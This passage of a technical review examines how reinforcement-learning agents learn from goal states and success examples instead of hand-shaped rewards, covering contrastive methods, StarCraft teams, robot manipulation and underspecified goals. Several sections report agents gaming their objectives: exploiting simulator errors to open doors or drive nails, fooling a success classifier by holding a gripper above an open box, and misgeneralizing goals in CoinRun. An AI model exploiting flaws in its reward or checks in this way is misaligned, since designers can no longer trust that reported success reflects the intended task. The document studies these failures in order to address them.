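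One comparison in the paper does isolate a form of human guidance. Liu and colleagues used the same contrastive algorithm in both conditions. On all four tasks, the agent succeeded considerably more often when it always pursued the hard goal than when it also practised on easier goals that people had chosen. When they repeated the comparison in the maze with a goal close to the start, both versions learned equally well within 500,000 steps, so the advantage seems to depend on the goal being hard.

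The single-goal policy also did better in three of four tests in which the researchers moved the lid or the peg by up to five centimetres in each direction, either at the start of an attempt or in the middle. This may be because it had seen more varied situations in training. The result counts against hand-picked practice goals, which help an agent in a different way from a dense reward.

Bastankhah and colleagues have since run the same algorithm in several other mazes and on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, with eight runs per setting. Their study extends the result, but it is not an independent replication because two of the five researchers also worked on the original paper.

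### Teams that all receive the same sparse reward

Nimonkar and colleagues applied contrastive learning to tasks with several agents. Their main tests were battles from the video game StarCraft, in which each unit on a team sees only part of the field and chooses its own actions. The goal was for the enemy team's total health to reach zero. The algorithms used for comparison received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise.

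Contrastive learning did far better than the other methods. Across five kinds of battle, its highest average win rates were between 84% and 100%. The strongest standard competitor, MAPPO, won 36% of the time in one kind and never won in the other four. Nimonkar and colleagues tried adding different kinds of random exploration to MAPPO on one battle, but it still never won. Two methods designed for sparse rewards almost never won that battle either.

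These results don't show how the algorithms perform with dense rewards, because none of them had one. The original versions of these battles also reward the team for individual enemies and penalise it for lost health. Nimonkar and colleagues removed those terms to make the comparison fair. A team trained by MAPPO with the usual rewards might win regularly. For the standard algorithms, they used settings that a benchmark had tuned to each task, and they did not tune their own method.

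The agents also did not have quite the same information. A reward of 0 does not indicate how badly a battle was lost. The contrastive agents trained on the enemy's total health at each later moment, so even before their first win they could learn which actions reduce it. To test whether this choice of goal mattered, Nimonkar and colleagues instead gave the agents a complete observation as their goal. Every enemy in it had zero health, and all other values came from an arbitrary moment in an earlier battle. The agents learned even better with this goal, so the designer does not have to single out health, though the full observation still contains it.

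They also kept the task and the goal fixed and exchanged the algorithm. After eight million steps on one of the battles, the average win rates were as follows:

| Algorithm, all learning from relabelled goals | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Contrastive learning with two networks | 82% |
| Contrastive learning with one network for all inputs | 31% |
| Imitation of relabelled episodes | 38% |
| Hindsight replay | 0% |

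The gap between the first two rows supports Liu and colleagues' suspicion about the critic. More generally, teams with the same goal can win most of their battles or none.

In a version of the game that randomises the units and their positions, MAPPO ended with a better policy than contrastive learning in battles with five units per team, but a worse one in battles with ten. Nimonkar and colleagues suspect that the randomness makes all the algorithms explore more, which would reduce the advantage of an algorithm that explores well on its own.

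In a third set of tests, each limb of a simulated robot was a separate agent, and the robot had to walk to a spot up to ten metres away. Out of 1,000 steps, a two-legged "half-cheetah" spent about 900 within half a metre of the spot, a four-legged "ant" about 270, and a humanoid three. With the standard algorithm used for comparison, all three robots spent close to zero steps there.

### Success examples with no other feedback

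Agents that learn from success examples also have trouble with exploration. Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, compare this to seeing a loaded dishwasher without seeing the long series of actions that filled it. They tested several methods on 19 simulated tasks and two real ones. The best of the existing methods gives a reward of 1 to the success examples and 0 to everything the agent does, then trains an ordinary critic. It learned slowly on the harder simulated tasks, such as unstacking and restacking two blocks, and solved neither real task.

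Ablett and colleagues' remedy, called VPACE, adds examples of simple actions such as reaching, grasping and lifting. The agent learns a separate policy for each action. During training, a scheduler switches between these policies and the policy for the main task, so the main policy can learn from a much wider range of experience.

With such varied experience, the critic's estimates could grow without limit, because it trains partly on those estimates. At γ = 0.99, with a reward of 1 at every step in a solved state, no state can be worth more than 100. But the critic gave some unfamiliar situations, such as gripping both blocks at once or nearly inserting the wrong block, higher values than the success examples. The agent then headed for those situations instead of the goal, and performance on several tasks became much worse as training went on.

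VPACE therefore adds a penalty to the critic's training whenever an estimate exceeds the average value of the success examples, $Q_{\max}$:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(Q(s,a)-Q_{\max},\,0\big)^2\Big]$$

In this formula λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a matching term penalises estimates that are impossibly low. If the critic's estimate for gripping both blocks is 130 when success is worth 100, the penalty is 900λ. With the penalty, the estimates stayed below the limit and the agent learned all the tasks consistently. Recursive classification of examples, another method that uses examples, does not have this fault, because its training targets can never exceed those of the success examples. Even so, the simpler method almost always did better in these tests, with or without the penalty.

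With 50 examples per task, which took less than a minute to collect, a real robot arm learned to open a drawer in about 100 minutes and a door in about 200. In simulation, cutting the number of examples from the usual 200 to 100 made little difference, but cutting it to ten considerably reduced performance on a task that required inserting a block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare.

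Ablett and colleagues compared examples of success with a true sparse reward and with a mix of examples and full demonstrations, but did not test dense rewards. Agents with the same extra tasks and a sparse reward never managed the stacking or insertion task, whereas examples show the agent from the start what success looks like. Adding full demonstrations to the examples lowered the agent's best performance. The researchers suspect that the agent could earn as much reward by imitating an intermediate state as by finishing the task, which is much the same fault as in a badly shaped reward.

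The extra tasks bring back some of the designer's ideas about how to do the job, since a shaping reward would usually encourage reaching, grasping and lifting too. Unlike a shaping reward, though, they affect what the agent experiences and not the objective of the main task's policy, which still trains only on examples of the finished task. That objective would not penalize the agent for finding a way to finish without lifting anything. After training, the designer discards the scheduler and the other policies.

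Learning from examples did not prevent unintended solutions either. In simulated tasks with a robot hand, the agent opened a door by hitting the handle without grasping it, and drove in a nail by throwing the hammer. These movements exploited errors in the simulator and, according to Ablett and colleagues, would almost certainly damage real equipment. The researchers got more skilful behaviour by restricting how the hand could move, without changing the examples.

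### What agents can learn from goals so far

The evidence now supports a modest form of Premise 3, which holds that agents can learn from goals alone. An agent given a single goal state can learn manipulation tasks that random exploration never solves, and teams of agents can learn to win battles before they have seen a victory.

Most of this evidence comes from simulations in which the agent receives exact positions. In experiments on physical robots, researchers usually made the task easier to discover. Vasan and colleagues trained four real robots from camera images in two to three hours each, with a reward of −1 per step until success. Before training, they chose time limits so that an untrained policy would hit the target at least ten times in 20,000 steps. In their simulations, the number of these early hits had been a good predictor of whether an agent would learn at all. In the hindsight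 replay work, researchers trained the box-lifting policy in simulation and then ran it on a real arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with small random errors in the measured positions, it succeeded in all five.

The argument against shaping also depends on a stronger claim, that the designer loses little by giving up a dense reward. The evidence for this is mixed. Simple distance rewards can do worse than a binary reward, as they did in the pushing and sliding tasks. But goal-only learning had its largest successes where the dense rewards it was compared with had failed with another algorithm, or where it wasn't compared with dense rewards at all. When Osman and colleagues compared their contrastive method with hand-written dense rewards, it did worse on six of 18 tasks.

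## Guidance learned from the goal instead of written by hand

The arm that learned to put the lid on the box received no reward for progress, yet it first succeeded after about 3,200 attempts, while random movement failed 600,000 times. Bastankhah and colleagues show that the algorithm that trained the arm guides the agent with a dense reward, which arises from the agent's own training and changes as it gains experience. Premise 2, that a goal state adds no guidance and so no bias, is therefore wrong for this algorithm.

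### The implicit reward in single-goal learning

The contrastive critic scores an action for the goal $g$ by the inner product of two lists of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$ and $\psi(g)$. Here the squares of each list's entries add up to 1, so the inner product is 1 if the lists are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The derivation assumes that training makes the list for a state and an action equal to the average list of the states that follow:

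$$\phi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_f)\big]$$

Here $s_f$ is the state in which the episode stops under the earlier stopping rule. Multiplying both sides by $\psi(g)$ and writing out the average over stopping times gives

$$\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(s_t)^{\top}\psi(g)\big]$$

Apart from the constant 1 − γ, the right-hand side is an ordinary return with a reward of $\psi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)$ in each state. So an agent that follows the critic's scores also maximises a reward for being in states that resemble the goal in its own representations. This reward is defined in every state, even before the first success.

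The assumption rarely holds exactly. An average of different lists of length one is shorter than one, so the two sides can be equal only if all the futures of an action share the same list. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that training makes these futures share a list when recorded episodes never overlap. They also prove that the two sides are roughly proportional when the lists are spread evenly in all directions, which is enough because a constant factor doesn't change which action is best. Real training meets neither condition exactly, so experiments are needed to show whether the implicit reward steers the agent.

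### Why the agent moves on from places it has searched

At the start of training, the critic gives nearly the same list to every state, including the goal, so every place looks promising. When the agent explores a region without finding the goal, the region's similarity to the goal falls.

This happens because the critic is trained to distinguish real futures from random ones. Suppose each list consists of a part of length 0.8 that points in the goal's direction and a remainder of length 0.6. If the remainders of a state and its real future agree, the pair scores 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. A state and a random future whose remainders are at right angles score 0.64, so the gap is only 0.36. Without the shared part, the remainders could grow to length 1, and the scores would be 1 and 0. The shared part adds the same amount to every score and leaves less length for the remainders, so training removes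 it, and the similarity to the goal falls from 0.8 to 0.

Bastankhah and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which the goal never appears in the data, the goal's list stays fixed, and all the lists start with a shared part plus random noise. The agent then heads for unexplored states because they still resemble the goal.

Once the agent reaches the goal, training makes the lists for the states it passed through more like the goal's, because the goal has now actually followed those states. No theorem guarantees this second phase, but in the experiments the states along successful paths did become highly similar to the goal, and this led the agent back to it.

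The first phase resembles R-MAX, a classic exploration algorithm that assumes every state offers the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise. The designer doesn't have to choose how heavily to weight exploration against the task reward, as ordinary exploration bonuses require.

### Changing the representations changes the route

Bastankhah and colleagues showed that the effect doesn't require a neural network by reproducing it in a small model without one. The agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which involves moving a stack of disks between three pegs. A table stored a list of 16 numbers for each arrangement of the disks, and the program included the result of every move. Until the agent first solved the puzzle, the lists for the arrangements it visited most often became the least similar to the goal's list, but after that they became the most similar.

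It seems to require the lists. When the researchers stored a single similarity value for each pair of arrangements instead, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience and ended with a low success rate.

They also tested the implicit reward directly in a maze with four rooms. They gave a patch in one room the same list as the goal, so that being there earned the same implicit reward. The agent visited that room much more often, and often detoured through the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave all the states in one room the opposite list, the agent avoided the room during and after training and found other routes. Without these changes, an agent placed near the goal went to the nearest region that looked like the goal to it, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal.

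Premise 2 is therefore false as stated, at least for this algorithm. The training objective contains no hints about the route, but the learning process supplies some, and they can mislead the agent. The premise is still right that these hints don't contain a designer's ideas about how to do the task, and that experience can correct them. If the agent is drawn to a place that isn't the goal, visiting it normally makes it less attractive. The planted patch stayed attractive because the researchers held its list fixed.

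The learned guidance can also distract an agent less than a novelty bonus does. In another version of the maze, one room had an extra coordinate that changed at random on every step, so most of the possible states differed only in this coordinate. An agent with a novelty bonus visited 91% of the possible states and spent two to four times as long in the room as the single-goal agent, which visited 36%. Without the random coordinate, the single-goal agent had covered slightly more of the maze than the agent with the bonus, so its lower percentage wasn't due to exploring less in general.

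### Predicted futures as a measure of progress

Other researchers deliberately compute a dense reward from the goal. *Occupancy Reward Shaping* (Venugopal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that learn only from recorded episodes and can't try anything new. A distant goal gives these agents a very faint signal. If an agent loses a point per step until it succeeds, with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the values of being 499 and 500 steps from the goal differ by less than 0.01 points. A tiny error in the critic can then make a step backwards look like progress.

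The method first trains a model on the recordings to predict which states tend to follow a given state and action. It then trains a second network to give each state and action a reward for each goal, based on the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the predicted futures and that goal. For a single goal state, this is the average squared distance between the predicted futures and the goal. Finally, an ordinary algorithm trains a policy on these rewards.

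The earlier example with the wall shows why this differs from rewarding closeness. An agent that walked round the wall was 4, 6, 3 and then 0 metres from the goal. Suppose that all the recorded agents took this route, and that any agent standing against the wall first went back to the start. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

| Position | Steps to the goal | Distance in metres | Reward from predicted futures |
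|---|---|---|---|
| Against the wall | 4 | 2 | −5.6 |
| Start | 3 | 4 | −4.4 |
| Corner of the wall | 2 | 6 | −0.9 |
| Past the wall | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The reward still uses straight-line distances but measures them from where agents went next, so the corner scores well even though it is the farthest point from the goal.

Venugopal and colleagues prove that the best policy under this reward takes the shortest path to the goal, as it does under a sparse reward. The proof does not use potentials, but it needs assumptions about which goals the agent can reach, how the world responds to actions, and what the recordings cover. Under these assumptions, being fewer steps from the goal never lowers the reward. An agent on a shortest path is never more steps from the goal than an agent that started at the same time on another path, so its reward is at least as high at every moment. The assumptions matter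 because if most of the recorded agents had stopped at the corner, the corner would rank below the wall.

On 13 simulated tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 20.0% with a sparse reward to 44.2% with the same underlying algorithm. An earlier method that learns a shaped reward from estimated travel times reached 35.8%. On the two tasks where the researchers also tried a reward based on plain distance, it did very little:

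| Task | Sparse reward | Distance reward | Predicted futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 0% | 3% | 56% |
| Arranging three cubes | 7% | 3% | 37% |

The designer still has to do some tuning. Changing one setting of the underlying algorithm from 0.6 to 0.9 reduced success in the giant maze from 56% to 1% but increased it on the cube task from 4% to 37%.

### Counting the steps that remain

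A robot can also learn to estimate how long a task will take to finish. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, started with a large model already trained on images and text. They trained it further on recordings of people operating robots, so that it could imitate their actions and predict the number of steps until the goal. The robot then practised by itself, with a reward equal to the drop in the predicted number of steps, $d$:

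$$r=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If the prediction falls from 30 steps to 28, the robot earns 2 points. If it drops a peg and the prediction rises to 45, it loses 17. The robot ends the attempt when the predicted number is close to zero.

Ghasemipour and colleagues show that this reward contains a potential-based part. Adding and subtracting $\gamma d(o_{t+1},g)$ gives

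$$r=-(1-\gamma)\,d(o_{t+1},g)+\big[d(o_t,g)-\gamma\,d(o_{t+1},g)\big]$$

The part in brackets is potential-based shaping whose potential is the negative of the predicted number of steps, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The remaining part penalizes the robot for every step that a human operator would still need. It has the same form as the distance penalties that failed in the hindsight replay experiments, but it measures distance in steps, so walking round a wall counts as progress from the start.

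This derivation does not prove that the best policy is the same as under a sparse reward, and it may differ. Suppose operators need ten more steps on average, and the robot can choose between two routes. The familiar route takes ten steps, and the predicted number of steps remaining falls by one each time. The faster route takes five steps but passes through a position that operators handle badly, so the prediction first jumps to 20 and then falls by 5 per step. At γ = 0.9, the value the researchers used, the discounted return is 6.5 for the familiar route and 5.5 for the faster one. A sparse reward would favour the faster route. Ghasemipour and colleagues present the preference for familiar situations as an advantage because it keeps the robot where the operators were skilled, but whether it helps depends on why the operators were slow elsewhere.

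On a real robot that pushes blocks around a table, practice raised the success rate from about 62% to 87%. The practice took about 20 hours, with one person looking after three or four robots, and added only about 3% to the number of recorded episodes for this kind of task. In another experiment, two robots learned to push a banana around the table, starting with a policy that had practised on blocks but had never handled a banana. Their success rate rose from 63% to 85% in eight hours. Both experiments compare success before and after practice, so they show that practising with this reward helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from the reward being dense.

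### Dense rewards that respect the triangle inequality

If an agent can go from A to B and from B to C, then going from A to C should take no longer than the two trips together. This is the triangle inequality. A quasimetric is a distance that satisfies this inequality but may differ by direction, as when climbing a hill takes longer than descending it. Some critics use networks that can only represent quasimetrics, so they don't need to learn the inequality from experience. Earlier proofs that the true values satisfy the inequality assumed a sparse reward.

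Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, extend the result to dense rewards built from the potential

$$\Phi(s,a,g)=-\frac{1-\gamma^{\,d(s,a,g)/\eta}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $d$ is a distance to the goal and $\eta$ is the distance that the agent covers per step. They prove that the inequality survives if the potential never overstates the remaining cost. A straight-line distance is suitable for this, since walls and detours can only make the real route longer. The designer chooses the distance formula in advance, so the agent learns a critic and a policy but not the reward.

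Valieva and Banerjee cite the potential theorem to support their claim that the optimal policy stays the same. That theorem covers potentials that depend only on the state, but theirs also depends on the action. The shaped value of an action is then its original value minus its own potential. Suppose two actions are worth −4 and −5, with potentials of −1 and −3. Neither potential overstates the cost, but the shaped values are −3 and −2, so the worse action looks better. The agent would have to add the potentials back before comparing actions, and Valieva and Banerjee list no such step among their changes to the code. As they describe the method, the optimal policy is therefore guaranteed to stay the same only if every action in a state has the same potential.

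They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand, running each task five times. Compared with sparse rewards, the dense rewards significantly improved learning on four tasks and did not significantly harm it on any. A small loss could easily go undetected in five runs, so these results don't fully support their claim that such rewards can never slow learning. They also suggest that dense rewards hurt performance in an earlier study because those rewards violated the condition on the potential. But they didn't test a potential that violates it, so this explanation is a conjecture.

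### Learning the task before the manner

A goal state shows where the robot should end up, but not how fast or how smoothly it should move. If these things matter, the designer usually has to write reward terms for them. Such terms are part of the intended task, but they can keep an agent from learning the rest of it. To avoid this, *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) keeps the hand-written reward but introduces its terms in stages. The agent first trains only on terms that help it complete the task, then also on terms for desirable behaviour.

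*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (Freitag, Ceder and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. In one experiment, a wheeled robot received 100 points for reaching its destination and smaller amounts for progress along a planned path. Once its policy reliably chose actions that the critic rated highly, training switched to the full reward, which also covered speed, gentle acceleration and staying close to the path. The program stored both versions of the reward for every step, so the agent could reuse its early experience after the switch.

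Freitag and colleagues also added a penalty for large actions to a set of standard control tasks. In some of these, such as making a simulated cheetah run, ordinary agents never learned the task and earned most of their reward from the added term. An untrained agent incurs the full penalty for moving and gets almost no reward for its attempts to run, so it soon learns to keep still. The two-stage agents did at least as well in almost every task, even when judged by the full reward, including the penalty. Comparing returns therefore indicates that many ordinary agents were stuck in local optima and that the reward itself was not the problem.

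The two-stage method doesn't change the final training objective, so it can't fix an objective that actually favours standing still. It also had no effect when the agent couldn't learn the task in the first stage. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* reports that the method works best when the task is learnable but the behavioural terms conflict with exploration, and that it makes the result less sensitive to how the designer weights those terms. This helps designers, who otherwise have to find the right weights by trial and error.

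*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that switching rewards abruptly can disrupt the critic and encourage agents to exploit loopholes. It recommends keeping the final objective visible throughout and checking each reward term separately, as well as the success rate.

### When learned guidance is inaccurate

Single-goal learning can correct its guidance because the agent keeps visiting the places that look promising. In the small model of the four-room maze, Bastankhah and colleagues also tried sending the agent toward a new random goal in every episode. Visited regions then kept some of their similarity to the real goal, and the agent often got trapped in small areas where that similarity was slightly higher. If the goal is impossible to reach, every state's similarity to it eventually falls to zero even in single-goal learning, and the agent,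 left without guidance, wanders at random.

Occupancy reward shaping and the steps-to-go method fix their rewards before the policy trains on them, so a wrongly favoured state keeps its reward however often the agent visits it. Venugopal and colleagues also expect their reward to give little guidance on puzzles like a large combination lock, where almost every predicted future is far from the goal.

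To measure how much the quality of the reward matters, Ghasemipour and colleagues gave robots the same kind of starting policy but took the rewards from three different models. Rewards from the model trained on images and text together gave the best results. Rewards from a model whose vision and language parts had trained separately led to much smaller gains, even when that model had seen four times as many robot recordings. With the third model, which had no such prior training, results varied widely between runs, and the robots hardly improved when there were few recordings.

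When the same model also decides whether the robot has succeeded, one mistake can corrupt both the guidance and the judgment of success. If the model predicts almost no remaining steps for an unfinished job, the robot collects the reward for completing the task and the attempt ends as a success. Ghasemipour and colleagues had a related problem with a simulated robot that had to push a peg into a socket. The cameras couldn't show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a small reward for meeting the actual success condition.

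## What goal states and success examples leave undetermined

One robot's cameras couldn't show whether a peg was fully in its socket, so no picture from them could have defined the task. Better cameras would have solved that problem, but premise 4, which holds that goal states or success examples capture the intended task, can fail even for an agent that observes everything.

### Two shelves

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person collecting success examples for a tidying robot. The person usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. Suppose the person supplies 100 examples, 80 with the object on a high shelf and 20 with it on a low one. Suppose also that some objects on each shelf don't count as tidied, for reasons the robot can't see, such as the owner wanting them elsewhere.

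The high shelf looks like the better choice, but this depends on how often the person used each shelf:

| How often the person used the high and low shelves | Success rate, high shelf | Success rate, low shelf |
|---|---|---|
| 160 and 20 times | 50% | 100% |
| 80 and 200 times | 100% | 10% |

Both histories produce the same 100 examples. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a state $s$ counts as success is

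$$p(\text{success}\mid s)=\frac{p_U(s\mid\text{success})}{p_U(s)}\;p_U(\text{success})$$

where $p_U$ describes what the user did. For the high shelf in the first history, this gives 0.8 ÷ (160/180) × (100/180) = 0.5. The examples reveal only the 0.8. Collecting 10,000 examples instead of 100 would measure that number more precisely but reveal nothing about the other two.

Methods usually fill this gap by assuming that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's own data. Recursive classification of examples makes this assumption, and according to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods made it implicitly.

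Suppose 10% of the robot's recorded shelf visits were to the high shelf and 90% to the low one. Under the usual assumption, the high shelf gets a score of 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the low shelf 0.2/0.9 ≈ 0.22. If the robot can place an object on the low shelf every time but on the high shelf only once in ten attempts, it will still choose the high shelf, because 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 is more than 0.22. It will then fail nine times out of ten, even if the owner doesn't care which shelf it uses.

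### Planning for the least favourable history

Eysenbach and colleagues also propose a worst-case version, in which the robot looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable history of the user's attempts. In that history, the more the robot uses a shelf relative to that shelf's share of the examples, the less reliable the shelf is. They solve for it exactly and show that a policy's worst-case score is proportional to

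$$\Big(\sum_s\sqrt{q(s)\,p^{\pi}(s)}\Big)^2$$

Here $q(s)$ is the share of success examples in state $s$, and $p^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time the agent spends there. The score is highest when the two match. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

If a robot can use both shelves easily, always choosing the high one scores 0.8, always choosing the low one scores 0.2, and an 80/20 split scores 1. The robot therefore copies the proportions in the examples. If the examples from one shelf later turn out to be mislabeled, some of its choices will still have been correct.

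This insurance is expensive when one shelf is much harder to use. If the robot succeeds once in ten attempts at the high shelf, the worst-case score is highest when it makes 29% of its attempts there. If both shelves are in fact equally acceptable, the results are as follows:

| What the robot assumes | Attempts at the high shelf | Objects put away |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assumption, with fixed data | 100% | 10% |
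| Usual assumption, with new data after every change of policy | 80% | 28% |
| Worst case | 29% | 74% |
| Both shelves equally acceptable | 0% | 100% |

In the second row, the robot values the high shelf somewhat less as its own data fills up with visits to it. It settles at 80% because it values the two kinds of attempt equally only at that point. Eysenbach and colleagues saw a similar effect in a navigation task with two groups of success examples. With a fixed dataset, the agent went straight to the nearer group, but when it regularly collected new data, it learned to visit both.

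They use this to argue that their ordinary method may already be fairly robust, but they call the supporting theorem "quite weak". The theorem assumes that some policy can match the examples exactly, which would require it to spend no time in other states, even on the way to its first success. The shelf numbers show how much the two methods can differ when no policy can do this. The researchers also report that their method worked in experiments that violated the usual assumption, so the error may often be harmless. It matters most when the outcomes that are easy for the user differ from those that are easy for the robot. Success examples are also most convenient then, because the user doesn't have to do the job the robot's way.

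### Is flicking the block creative or unintended?

Specifying exactly which final states count as success still leaves the robot's method open. In the single-goal experiments, some policies flicked the block into the other bin. Liu and colleagues call such strategies creative and suggest they may emerge because of the lack of human guidance.

The flick satisfies the training objective because the block ends up where the goal state shows it. The flick is unintended only if the designer minds rough handling. If the state records only positions, a cracked block and an intact one look identical to the agent, so training can't discourage cracking the block.

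"Creative" and "unintended" can therefore describe the same policy, and the designer can't use the success rate to decide between them. Someone has to watch the robot, and watch it again after every retraining, because the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

Rough behaviour during training is a separate problem. Before the arm learned to place the lid, it punched the lid to flip it over. It also pushed the block far away and knocked the peg against the box. Liu and colleagues describe some of this behaviour as play, and it does no damage in a simulator. A physical robot would treat real objects the same way, perhaps for thousands of attempts before its first success.

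The designer could try to prevent side effects by including more of the scene in the goal. If the goal shows an intact vase beside the box, the robot can't reach the goal after breaking the vase. But a complete goal state also rules out harmless changes. If someone puts a cup on the table while the robot works, the robot can match the recorded state only by removing the cup. A goal that covers only the lid and the box avoids this problem but doesn't protect the vase. Nimonkar and colleagues prefer partial goals because designers usually want any state with a certain property, such as a basketball in the hoop, rather than one particular state, though someone still has to choose that property.

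### Reaching one goal in a way that blocks the next

When a partial goal is one step in a longer task, the agent may reach it in a state from which the next goal is hard or impossible to reach. Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) studied this problem in *A tale of two goals*, using agents that follow a series of intermediate goals from a hand-built planner.

In one task, a simulated car drives through a hallway at constant speed and can only steer. Each goal specifies only a position, so the car may arrive facing any direction. If the next goal is around a corner, a car facing the wrong way can't turn in time. It hits a wall and stays stuck until the episode ends.

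The researchers compared three kinds of agent. One knew only the final goal, one knew only the next intermediate goal, and one knew the next two. All used the same learning algorithm with hindsight replay, and each result is an average over 50 runs:

| Task | Final goal only | Next goal only | Next two goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a hallway | 86% | 20% | 100% |
| Ball in a winding maze | 2% | 98% | 100% |
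| Cart balancing a pole | 93% | 99% | 99% |
| Walking humanoid | 0% | 0% | 46% |

The humanoid's goals specified only where its torso should be. The agent that was shown only the next goal sometimes reached it with an overly wide step and then couldn't continue. The agent that was shown the next two goals learned to arrive in a posture from which it could keep walking, though it still failed more than half the time.

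The success rates don't reflect problems in the other two tasks. In the maze, reaching a goal ended the task during training, so the agent that knew only the next goal had no reason to slow down. It raced to each goal, bounced off the walls at the turns, and took about 510 steps to finish instead of 335. On the cart, reaching a goal did not end the task, and the agent had learned to stop and balance at each goal. It slowed down at every intermediate goal as if it were the last. The same partial goal therefore made the agent too fast in one task and too slow in the other, depending on how episodes ended.

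Looking further ahead made learning harder, though in principle it should help. The humanoid's success rate fell from 46% to 18% when it looked three or four goals ahead, and to zero when it combined the next goal with the final one. In the car task, Serris and colleagues found signs that the critic learns the value of the first few goals and mostly ignores those further away.

Specifying the whole state at every step would remove the ambiguity, but the planner would then have to choose a suitable posture for each goal, and the agent would have to reproduce it. Serris and colleagues cite an earlier method that specified complete states and measured closeness to them with a dense reward. Position dominated the reward, so agents often learned to reach the right place and ignore their joint angles.

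### States that fool a success classifier

Many methods train a classifier to tell success examples apart from other states, then use its output as the reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) points out that an agent can learn to exploit such a classifier just as it can exploit a hand-written reward.

Suppose every success example shows a closed box with the gripper just above it, and the other training states show an open box with the gripper somewhere else. A classifier can separate the two groups perfectly using only the gripper's position. An agent trained on the classifier's output may then hold the gripper above an open box, a combination that was not in the classifier's training data. The designer could add this case to the unsuccessful states, but nobody can list in advance every state that a classifier might misclassify.

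Fu and colleagues instead let the agent find these states. Their method, called VICE, repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record the states and actions.
2. Retrain the classifier to distinguish the success examples from these recordings.
3. Update the policy to make the classifier's idea of success more likely.

If the agent finds a state that fools the classifier, that state soon appears among the recordings, and retraining lowers its score. The classifier's output has a fixed form:

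$$D(s,a)=\frac{p(s,a)}{p(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $p$ is the learned quantity that guides the policy, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses the action. Say the gripper trick has $p=0.8$ and the policy rarely chooses it, with $\pi=0.2$. The output is then 0.8, so the classifier rates the trick as a probable success. Once the policy chooses the trick with a probability of 0.9, the trick is common in the recordings but absent from the examples. To bring the output down to 0.1, training has to reduce $p$ to 0.1, which makes the policy less likely to choose the trick.

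Once the agent achieves a real success, that success appears in both the recordings and the examples. The best output is 1/2 whenever the success is equally common in both, that is, when $p = \pi$. Retraining therefore drives the agent away from the trick but not from success.

This method corrects an exploit only after the agent has used it, which may be too late if the exploit damages something. It also corrects only behaviour that looks different from the examples. It can still fail to learn hard tasks. Fu and colleagues report that VICE substantially outperformed learning from a sparse reward, but it was one of the methods that made no progress on the bin and nail tasks in Eysenbach and colleagues' comparison.

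### Features that the examples happen to share

A classifier can also correctly classify every state it has been given and still have learned the wrong task. An arm can likewise learn the wrong task when the box never moves during training.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents kept their skills but applied them to a different goal. The agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it at random in even a small share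 of the training levels.

These agents were trained on an ordinary reward for collecting the coin, so goal states and success examples did not cause the failure. Using them would not have prevented it either, because a hundred pictures of an agent touching a coin at the end of a level fit both "get the coin" and "get to the end".

An agent can also neglect part of a goal state that the designer specified completely. In *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) gave agents a target position and a target velocity of zero. Contrastive learning brought the agent to the right place but tended to neglect its speed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the random states that the critic learns to reject. Those states mostly come from other places, so the critic can tell them apart from the agent's real future states by position alone, and training does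 little to make it use velocity.

### Tasks without an end state

Some tasks have no final state that an image could show. A unicyclist has to stay balanced, and a self-driving car has to avoid collisions for the whole trip. Fu and colleagues handle such tasks by separating the event the designer cares about from when it should happen. In their method, the designer can ask for the event to happen at every step (ALL), at one particular step (AT), or at least once (ANY).

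Suppose the event is that the floor is clean, and three policies have different chances of achieving it at each of three steps:

| Chance of a clean floor at steps 1, 2 and 3 | ALL | AT step 3 | ANY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For ALL, the chances multiply. For ANY, the chance from step $t$ onwards is

$$P_t=p_t+(1-p_t)P_{t+1}$$

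because the event either happens now or still has to happen later. A policy that cleans the floor and then makes a mess of it gets full marks under ANY and none under ALL. A photograph of a clean floor is compatible with all three requests, so the designer has to choose one.

The choice between AT, ANY and ALL also affects what the designer has to supply. Examples of the event are enough for AT and ANY, but Fu and colleagues need full demonstrations for ALL, because every moment of the expert's behaviour is then an example of the event. Their method therefore loses the main convenience of success examples for tasks like balancing or avoiding a collision.

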